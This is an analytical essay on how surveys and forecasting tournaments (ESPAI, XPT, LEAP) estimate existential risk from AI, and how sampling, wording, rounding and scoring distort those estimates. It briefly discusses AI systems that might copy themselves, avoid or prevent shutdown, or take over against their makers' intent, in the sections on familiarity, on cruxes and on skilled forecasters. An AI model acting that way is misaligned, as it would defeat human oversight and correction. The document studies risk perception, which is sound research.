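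Nobody has measured R. AI Impacts suggests measuring it by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing how the answers change. If the extra money brought in many reluctant people and their estimates were lower, R would be above 1.

### Samples chosen by interest

All three corrections require the organisers to have a list of the population before anyone replies. Many surveys of AI risk have no such list, or have one that the organisers drew up from people already interested in the subject.

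A survey's results can depend heavily on which experts are invited. Müller and Bostrom sent the same questionnaire to four groups and asked each for the probability that machines able to do most human jobs would lead to an existential catastrophe. The mean answer was 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 18% at a conference on the philosophy of AI, 8% among the 100 most cited authors in AI, and 6% among members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised the conferences, and response rates there were 65% and 49%. The rates were 29% among the most cited authors and 10% among the Greek association's members.

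The 59 safety leaders in the working set are an extreme case. They attended the summit on existential risk and agreed to share their answers publicly. Their mean estimate was 34%, compared with the median of 25%, and nine of them answered 70% or above. After the results came out, one critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular set of ideas. An organiser replied that an event about existential risk was bound to select for that.

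Reweighting these 59 answers cannot make them represent the views of AI researchers in general. The lowest answer was 5%, so a weighted median cannot fall below 5%, whatever the weights. In ESPAI, 42% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%. The two questions differ, but such views are common among AI researchers, and nobody in the summit sample expressed them.

The Harvard audience had a wider range of opinions, but its answers are hard to reweight because nobody knows how likely each kind of person was to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an evening lecture promoting the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after. Half of them worked outside academia, 15% were retired, and only eight were faculty or academic researchers in any subject. Reweighting the answers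 to represent AI researchers would also mean extrapolating from a handful of people who chose to attend a talk promoting that book.

Another question at the event gives a rough idea of how strong the selection was. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% agreed in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates that used the same wording. If the audience had come from a population with the undergraduates' views, people who agreed would have been about 20 times as likely to attend and answer as people who disagreed or were unsure. Age and two years of AI progress must explain some of the gap, but even an R of 3 looks high for ESPAI.

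The audience's median answer also depended on when the organisers asked, rising from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band in about an hour.

### Is familiarity a bias or a form of knowledge?

People who have studied AI risk may understand it better than other respondents do. Giving their answers less weight to correct for the bias described above could therefore mean discounting the survey's best-informed answers.

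For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 responses. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term means the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew it better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated" (a correlation of −0.23). Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", or ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

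Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Building AI systems and judging what could go wrong with them are different skills, and he quotes Roman Yampolskiy's comparison with software developers, who aren't necessarily security experts. A sceptic's low estimate deserves less weight if their main reason is that we can switch the machine off and they have never heard the argument that a capable system might prevent this.

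The opposite reading is that people worry first and then learn the vocabulary. People who can define transubstantiation are more likely than average to be Catholic, but that isn't evidence for the doctrine. The correlation of −0.23 is also weak, since familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Fewer than a dozen safety researchers took part, most of them recruited from the fellowship that funded the study, and they could have produced much of the correlation on their own. They were also slightly less familiar than the other participants with some standard machine learning ideas, so it isn't obvious whose gaps in knowledge matter more.

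An experiment could distinguish between the two interpretations. Field randomly assigned each participant a short text, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. With 87 people split among four texts and about five minutes' reading each, only a very large effect would have shown up.

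At the Harvard event, 15 people who had heard only "a little" about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. So exposure to the arguments can make newcomers more worried, at least in the short term. This somewhat supports the knowledge reading, but a persuasive speaker could have the same effect with bad arguments.

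ESPAI gives a rough measure of how much the results depend on who answers. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking more should improve a forecast, but that people may also think about AI risk because it already worries them. One of their tables shows a much larger gap, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. But another table gives the first group a median of 5%, which can't be right if 71% of them answered above 10%, so the 9% is safer to use.

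In log-odds, the step from 5% to 9% is 0.63, and the gap between ESPAI's 5% and the safety leaders' 25% is 1.85. Even if that step came entirely from knowledge, thinking harder about the question, as ESPAI measured it, would explain only about a third of the gap. The rest could come from deeper expertise, how the summit's organisers chose guests, the broader question or the later date. Someone who thinks the step reflects knowledge could reasonably use 9% for AI researchers instead of 5%. The safety leaders' figure should stay a separate estimate with its own stated weight, so that readers who think it mostly reflects selection can exclude it.

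## How wording and answer format change the number

Even if every researcher on ESPAI's list had replied, the result would still depend on the wording of the question and the answer format. The most extreme example comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT. One group put the risk of human extinction at 1 in 20 when they answered in percentages, and at 1 in 15 million when they used a different format.

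### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute surveyed 912 college graduates, recruited through the online platform Prolific, and published the results in its 2023 report on the tournament. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%, also between those of the other two groups.

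The organisers then re-surveyed people from the same sample, first showing them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each risk. The median for extinction from any cause was now 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than the earlier 5%. The median for extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than the earlier 2%. Each drop is more than 13 units of log-odds, about three times the distance between the lowest and highest estimates in the working set.

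The organisers had changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so either change could be responsible. Readers argued about this under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's 2023 post about the report. One blamed the format, because people usually see "1 in X" used for lotteries and percentages for elections. Another suspected the examples and suggested showing rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and common ones as "1 in X" (1 in 6 for a roll of a die) instead.

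Format has some effect by itself. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone with a fixed sense of the danger might therefore choose a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format, but this effect seems very unlikely to explain a 600,000-fold difference.

The examples probably matter more. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the organisers removed the rarest example from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining probability. They may have meant only that extinction was less likely than any of the listed examples. If so, the 1 in 30 million figure partly reflects which examples the organisers chose.

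### Is the experts' 5% an artefact too?

The public and the experts gave similar percentages, and the public's answers fell sharply in the new format. This may suggest that the experts' answers would fall too, and that people write "5%" when they mean "small", but it doesn't establish either. In an example Karger gave from a podcast, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and then, as he recalled it, put the chance at about 15%.

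By September 2024 the institute hadn't tried the "1 in X" format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting on the 2023 post in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the superforecasters' answers fell by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, the XPT medians for AI extinction would be about 1 in 260,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 330,000 for experts, making the experts the less worried group.

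Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' FAQ, gives several reasons to doubt that ESPAI has this problem. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents answered 10% or 50%, and they are unlikely to have all meant something tiny. As of October 2025, she knew of only one experiment that had found the effect, and even if others confirmed it, the lower answers wouldn't necessarily be more reliable. She also argues that people who think longer about the subject should come across other rare events and lower their estimates, yet the respondents who had thought most about it gave similar or slightly higher ones.

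The point about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because the public's median was also 5% and the same people later gave tiny probabilities. The argument from longer thought has the weakness discussed in the previous section, that worried people may be the ones who think most about AI risk.

The XPT provides better evidence. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, so the percentage format didn't stop them from giving a one-in-a-million answer. The experts had four months of discussion in which to notice if they had written a far higher number than they meant, but Karger and colleagues found that neither group changed its forecasts much. A different format therefore probably would not lower tournament participants' estimates as much as it lowered the public's. ESPAI's respondents spent only about 16 minutes on the whole survey, so a large drop is harder to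 rule out for them.

### Testing formats on questions with known answers

To find out which format produces more accurate answers, and not just whether the answers differ, researchers need to ask about rare events whose frequency they know. Karger, for example, asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a person in the US will die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true value of around 1 in 50,000.

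In 2024 Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind with the institute. After a few hundred people had made forecasts, some formats were producing more accurate answers, though Karger didn't know whether this would hold up. The result may also not carry over to AI, because there is a base rate for deaths from stings but not for AI extinction. Karger suggested working up to AI extinction through intermediate cases, such as the chance of a person being killed by lightning 50 years from now, where past data are less relevant but still useful.

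### Anchoring or agreement?

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. The XPT's background material included a list of earlier estimates of existential risk from AI, most of them around 5%. The AI experts' first forecasts, made in private, had a median of 6%, so they may have anchored on the list. The superforecasters started at 0.5%, so the list can't have strongly anchored everyone.

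The experts could also have ended up near 5% because they were convinced by the same arguments as the people on the list, or because they deferred to those people. Karger remembered an expert who based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who objected that this was just one philosopher's opinion.

Organisers could tell these explanations apart by randomly assigning experts to see no earlier estimates, real estimates near 5%, or a 5% figure that they are told was drawn at random. If the random figure shifts answers towards 5% as much as the real estimates do, the cause is anchoring. If only the real estimates have an effect, the experts are treating them as evidence, which may be sensible. If the group that saw no estimates also answers about 5%, experts can reach that figure without seeing earlier ones. If either anchoring or deference affected the XPT experts,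 their 3% is not fully independent of the estimates they had read.

### ESPAI's alternative wordings

ESPAI put each of its three extinction questions to a random group of respondents. The median answer was 10% for the question about losing control of AI and 5% for the other two. Because the groups were random and the 2022 survey also had two medians of 5% and one of 10%, neither differences between respondents nor chance is likely to explain the gap.

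The step from 5% to 10% is 0.75 in log-odds, far smaller than the effect in the public survey. It may also exaggerate the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If nobody answers between 5% and 10%, the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share answering 5% or less falls from 51% to 49%.

Wording had a much larger effect on ESPAI's forecasts of when AI will match people. Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but the full automation of every occupation didn't reach 50% until 2116. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites this 69-year gap as an example of how much wording can change an answer. A researcher who worked on LEAP replied that tasks and occupations aren't obviously the same thing. But an occupation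 is made up of tasks, so it is hard to see why automating every occupation should take decades longer.

The gap affects risk estimates that depend on timelines. Someone who multiplies a conditional forecast by the chance of human-level AI before 2100 would use a chance above 50% with the first wording and below 50% with the second.

### Rounding and zeros

People also round their answers, and the effect depends on which average the analyst uses. For example, the ten invented answers 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 50% and 80% have a mean of 16.4% and a median of 5%, close to ESPAI's mean of 16.2% and median of 5%. If the person who said 50% only meant "I have no idea", 5 percentage points of the invented mean come from an answer that wasn't an estimate.

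A log-odds average converts every answer to log-odds, takes the mean and converts the result back to a probability. It dampens high answers but is extremely sensitive to very low ones. The odds of a 0% event are 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a single 0% answer makes the average 0%, whatever the other answers are. Similarly, a single 100% answer makes the average 100%, and if a group gives both answers, the average is undefined. Analysts therefore have to decide how to handle zeros, and their choice can change the result several-fold.

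| What the analyst does with the one 0% answer | Mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps it | 16.4% | 5% | 0% |
| changes it to one in a million | 16.4% | 5% | 2.7% |
| changes it to 0.1% | 16.4% | 5% | 5.3% |
| leaves it out | 18.2% | 5% | 8.0% |

Zeros are common enough for this to matter. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* found that zeros made up 3–6% of the XPT's answers on extinction, depending on the type of risk, and that most came from superforecasters.

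Grace suspects that many of ESPAI's answers of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a percent. She points out that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. In the invented set, changing the 0% and both 1% answers to one in a million leaves the median at 5% and the mean at 16.2%, but the log-odds average is then only 0.4%. The median is therefore the safest of the three for individual survey answers. Averaging the log-odds of the five medians in the working set avoids this problem because none of them is close to zero.

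### A share of votes is not a probability

Organisers sometimes ask for one quantity and report another, as with LEAP's 23% for rapid progress. The survey asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the average answer as the chance of rapid progress, then corrected this in late 2025 after criticism on the EA Forum.

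The pseudonymous writer titotal explained the difference with an example. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 49 of 57 panellists (86%) to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 13 of them (23%) will choose it anyway. The expected share of votes is

share = P × a + (1 − P) × b

where P is the probability of rapid progress, a is the share who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b is the share who would choose it if it didn't. This gives 0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 23% = 37%, slightly above the 35% that titotal gives. LEAP scores answers by squared error, which rewards people for reporting this expected share, so the expert should answer 37% despite believing in a 23% chance.

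Working backwards from the published 23% is impossible without knowing a and b:

P = (share − b) / (a − b)

If the panel were always unanimous and right, a 23% share for "rapid" would imply a 23% probability of rapid progress. If 60% of the panel would choose "rapid" when it happened and nobody would otherwise, the same share would imply a 38% probability. With the voting pattern in titotal's example, it would imply that rapid progress has almost no chance.

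Some respondents probably answered the simpler question by mistake. The scenarios and instructions were three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster said he had misread them. The published average may therefore mix shares with probabilities in unknown proportions, and we can't separate them with a formula.

The institute asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. It told titotal that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, which is fair, since this was one question out of 18. But it was the key question for someone who needs a weight for rapid progress. To fix this, titotal suggests asking for each person's own probability and adding separate questions about the votes, which can be scored.

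### What can be corrected

The public experiment can't justify adjusting experts' estimates by a fixed factor. Dividing everyone's odds by about 600,000, the factor from that experiment, would turn a 90% chance that AI kills everyone into about 1 in 68,000, and nobody who says 90% means that. The factor also depended on the list of examples, and it came from members of the public who may have had no settled view.

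A better approach is to randomise the format within the group whose estimate is in question. Organisers could split respondents into four equal groups, answering either in percentages or as "1 in X", with or without examples of rare events. Comparing the groups' median log-odds would show how much each change matters. Organisers could also show people their answer in the other format ("5%, which is 1 in 20") and let them revise it. LEAP would be a good place to try this, since the researcher who replied to the criticism said the panel already includes framing tests.

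Until such results are available for a group, its published median should stay unchanged, next to the group's results for any other wordings. For ESPAI, that means 5%, with a range of 5–10% before any adjustment for event or date. The range doesn't account for any effect of asking for percentages. The other estimates in the working set are also percentages, so they could share any bias this causes.

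## Forecasting tournaments and the weight a track record earns

ESPAI's respondents lose nothing by giving a careless answer. Tournament organisers try to get better estimates by giving people months to think, making them argue with opponents and paying those who do well. They also invite people who have already shown that they can forecast. If that skill carries over to AI, the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% deserves more weight than any other estimate in the working set; otherwise it is one opinion among several.

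### How the XPT worked

About half of the XPT's 169 participants were superforecasters and the rest were experts. They first worked alone, entering a probability and their reasons for each question, and then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team read another team's written case before its members made their final forecasts. Hadshar explains that the tournament rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy, with prizes for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

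The institute could score a question about 2024 by waiting two years. For every date after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring instead. Participants gave their own probability and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those whose predictions came closest got the highest scores.

The method is meant to reward careful work even though nobody will know the truth for decades. Suppose two groups of careful people study the same evidence, can't see each other's answers, and are each paid for predicting the other group's median. Each group's best prediction is the conclusion it reaches through its own careful work.

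Participants can score just as well with any number they all expect each other to give. If they all expect a median of 5% because they have seen 5% in every earlier survey, then predicting 5% wins, whether the best-supported estimate is 0.01% or 50%. The XPT's participants also entered their own forecasts separately from their predictions of the others' forecasts, so someone could score well while believing something quite different. No payment depended on whether that belief was right.

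Hadshar reports that superforecasters scored higher than experts, and that within both groups higher scorers gave lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of experts gave 3% for an AI catastrophe, compared with 12% for the AI experts as a whole. There is some evidence that people who score well on reciprocal questions are also more accurate on short-range ones. If they are also more accurate on long-range questions, the tournament's headline figures are too high.

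One less flattering explanation is that the superforecasters may have done better simply because they know one another. Their advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters' answers, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together.

People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which penalises anyone with an unusual view. Suppose everyone guesses a group's median by going halfway, in log-odds, from their own estimate to the true median of 0.38%. Someone who believes 0.5% will guess 0.44%, which is nearly right, while someone who believes 25% will guess 3.4%, about nine times the true median. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. But this tendency can't be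 the whole explanation, because it would favour people close to the median, and the best-scoring superforecasters were well below it.

### Four months without agreement

The AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between them narrowed modestly, from 2.5 to 2.1 in log-odds. Dropout may explain some of that narrowing, since 51% of the experts left, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

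Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement would be puzzling if people were patiently weighing evidence, but makes sense if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed. They argue that the risk of embarrassment fades as the forecast date gets further away, and note in support that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because someone who sincerely thinks the danger will come from systems that nobody has built yet would produce the same pattern.

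The debates may also have been poor. One superforecaster who took part complained that the discussion was spread over dozens of questions and stopped being productive after a couple of weeks. He also said that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as another round of hype, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

The experts weren't a neutral sample either. According to the institute's 2023 report, 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Members of the movement look for the most effective ways to do good and often treat AI risk as a priority. The XPT experts' 3% and the safety leaders' 25% therefore come partly from the same community.

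Individual XPT forecasts of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, according to a comment under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*. These figures exclude seven people.

### A longer argument between fewer people

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with the 22 people in Rosenberg and colleagues' project, this time only on AI risk. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 11 sceptics, made up of nine superforecasters and two experts, and 11 worried participants, all experts whom the project's funder and people in effective altruism had recommended. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the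 median worried participant 31.

At the start, the median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 25% among the worried and 0.10% among the sceptics. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and many of those who changed their minds didn't attribute the change to the discussion. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

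The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic by about 1.2 points.

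Some invented numbers show why answering a good question narrows a disagreement so little. A worried person puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 60% chance that testers will find these abilities. She would go up to 25% if they did and down to 12.5% if they didn't, which averages to her current 20%. A sceptic at 0.12% gives the finding a 20% chance, and would go up to 0.4% if it happened and down to 0.05% if it didn't. If the real chance is 40%, she will on average end up at 17.5% and he at 0.19%, so the gap narrows by 2.6 percentage points. If they had both given the finding a 40% chance from the start, the expected gap wouldn't have changed, because each person's estimate would already have allowed for both outcomes. A crux is therefore expected to bring two people's estimates closer only if they disagree about how likely the near-term finding is.

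The two sides hardly disagreed on some major developments. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically important fields. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450. This fits their near-agreement about the risk of severe harm over the next thousand years. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones, and put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. Results from 2030 won't do much to settle these differences.

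### Has the gap lasted until 2026?

LEAP allows a later comparison, although with different people. Its panel started with a few hundred experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the Wave 9 experts' medians for slow and rapid AI progress. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the same experts' unconditional medians, so readers don't have to combine the conditional forecasts themselves.

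| Probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress (2026) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress (2026) | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| LEAP experts, no condition (2026) | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| XPT AI experts (2022) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| XPT superforecasters (2022) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The LEAP experts' 5% estimate for AI catastrophe by 2100 is almost exactly halfway, in log-odds, between the estimates of the two XPT groups. Multiplying it by 0.2, the rough ratio of extinction to catastrophe risk in the XPT, gives about 1% for AI extinction. LEAP recruited more widely than the XPT, and far fewer of its experts had to commit to months of argument about existential risk, so the difference between the two expert estimates doesn't show that experts have become less worried since 2022.

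The institute's summary of Wave 9 gives catastrophe medians only for experts, so the gap between experts and superforecasters can be judged only indirectly. In 2022 the experts' odds of a catastrophe by 2100 were about six times the superforecasters'. For the gap to be as wide now, LEAP's superforecasters would have to put the risk at about 0.8%, well below the 2.13% that superforecasters gave in 2022.

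The superforecasters, however, thought an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was slightly more likely than the experts did. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from LEAP's first and eighth waves on how important AI will be. The superforecasters' most common answer changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century", although most participants' forecasts changed little.

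So the gap on catastrophe has probably narrowed, mainly because LEAP's experts are less worried than the XPT's were. It is harder to say whether the gap on extinction has narrowed. The two groups were further apart on extinction than on catastrophe in 2022, and they could agree about smaller disasters but still disagree widely about whether AI could kill everyone.

### The record so far

The case for giving superforecasters extra weight rests on their accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking part in the XPT was therefore a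 sign of forecasting skill, but superforecasters were not clearly more accurate than experts.

Neither group has a strong track record. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which supports pooling forecasts more than it supports trusting either group.

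Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Three of the four results below are scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Experts' divided by superforecasters' |
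|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The ratios in the last column measure how strongly each result favours the experts. The four results aren't independent, because all of them came out as they did when language models improved faster than expected. If we count them as a single surprise with a typical ratio, someone who began with no preference should now favour the experts as judges of AI progress by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

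The experts look less impressive on the climate questions. Climate experts expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts in both fields expected faster technical progress in their own subject than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on carbon capture. The AI experts may have had real insight, or specialists may tend to be optimistic about their own field and AI happened to be one where the optimistic forecasts were closer.

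More recent results also show people underestimating AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts from several groups, including LEAP, where he is a panellist. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did too, but by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd's forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 was higher than most panellists', but the best models reached 94% in September.

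The biggest miss was in mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI researchers in the December 2024 round of ESPAI were even more doubtful. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

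AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, when OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long, in a language that computers can check, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day.

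An early success doesn't refute a forecast of 60% by 2040. The better test is how much probability the experts had put on success in 2026. If the yearly chance were constant over 15 years, it would be 1 − 0.4^(1/15), or about 6%. Most experts presumably expected the chance to rise over time, so their figure for 2026 was probably lower.

### From capability to catastrophe

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress may have underestimated the danger too, because faster progress than expected is a good reason to put more weight on LEAP's rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. But someone who accepts the LEAP experts' medians would start at a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and would raise that only to 10% even if they were certain of rapid progress.

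When the XPT superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their estimate of extinction risk rose only to 1%, still below the experts' 3%.

A stronger conclusion would require evidence that the conditional forecasts were also too low, and benchmark scores don't provide it. Fast progress can even be reassuring, since the worried participants in the adversarial collaboration said they would be less worried if years of progress passed without AI developing the dangerous abilities on their list. Todd also points out that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. AI can therefore become much better at mathematics than anyone predicted while its wider effects stay close to what forecasters expected.

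### Good forecasters with high estimates

Some skilled forecasters consider the risk substantial, which the XPT results can obscure. In 2022 Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with an excellent record on short-range questions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. A takeover needn't kill anyone, so this figure isn't comparable with the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction. But if only a tenth of takeovers ended in extinction, the group's extinction figure would be 2.5%, more than six times as high.

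Samotsvety's members had probably spent longer on the question than most XPT superforecasters and may have known more about the technology. They may also have chosen the question because AI risk already worried them, which is the same selection problem that affects surveys.

AI models now have forecasting track records too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. The institute now asks four leading models for the probability of an AI catastrophe and publishes the median. In September 2026 the median was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures were more than twice those of the LEAP experts. The models' individual estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

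These figures shouldn't count as an independent estimate. Companies with an interest in the answer trained the models on text that includes much of the published debate about AI risk, quite possibly including the XPT and ESPAI results. ForecastBench can't test the models' judgment about 2100 any more than an old geopolitical tournament can test a person's. But the figures do show that accuracy on short-range questions doesn't reliably go with a low estimate.

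In the XPT data, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks.

### Letting the record set the weights

The best-known way of turning accuracy into weights is the classical model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed. Experts first answer test questions from their own field, with answers that the analyst knows. For each question they give a low, a middle and a high number, chosen so that the truth should be below the low one 5% of the time, between the low and middle ones 45% of the time, between the middle and high ones 45% of the time, and above the high one 5% of the time. The analyst then measures how far the results depart from these shares:

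D = sum over the four ranges of s × ln(s / e)

Here s is the share of true answers that fell in a range and e is the expected share. With N test questions, the analyst compares 2 × N × D with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. This gives the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, and that probability is the calibration score. The expert's weight is

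weight = calibration score × information score

where the information score is higher for people who give narrower ranges. Anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen cut-off gets no weight at all.

Suppose two experts answer 20 questions. The true answers fall in the first expert's four ranges 1, 8, 10 and 1 times, close to the ideal of 1, 9, 9 and 1, so the calibration score is 0.97. The second expert keeps guessing too low, so the counts are 1, 6, 7 and 6 and the score is 0.004. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets more than 200 times the second's weight.

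Such large differences in weight are only reasonable if the test questions resemble the real one and don't all depend on the same thing. An engineer can test experts on past pipe failures before asking them about future ones. For AI catastrophe, the available tests are benchmark scores, revenues and mathematical proofs, which mostly depend on how fast AI is improving. Twenty of them might contain hardly more information than two or three, but the chi-squared formula treats them as 20 separate trials. Nobody knows whether people who are good at predicting benchmarks are better at predicting extinction.

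A simpler calculation averages the log-odds of the two XPT medians for AI extinction, 0.38% and 3%, weighting each group by its record. It shows how much the combined estimate depends on the choice of test.

| Record that sets the weights | Weight on the experts | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All 38 resolved questions, on which the groups tied | 50% | 1.1% |
| Four AI results, counted as one surprise | 74% | 1.8% |
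| Four AI results, counted as independent | 98% | 2.9% |

The first row is the most sensible default. Anyone who thinks the AI results are the only relevant test could defend 1.8%, but 2.9% requires counting the same surprise four times. One could also reasonably lean towards the superforecasters, because whether AI could kill everyone depends partly on wars, governments and logistics, and AI researchers aren't specialists in those, but no resolved question supports this argument yet.

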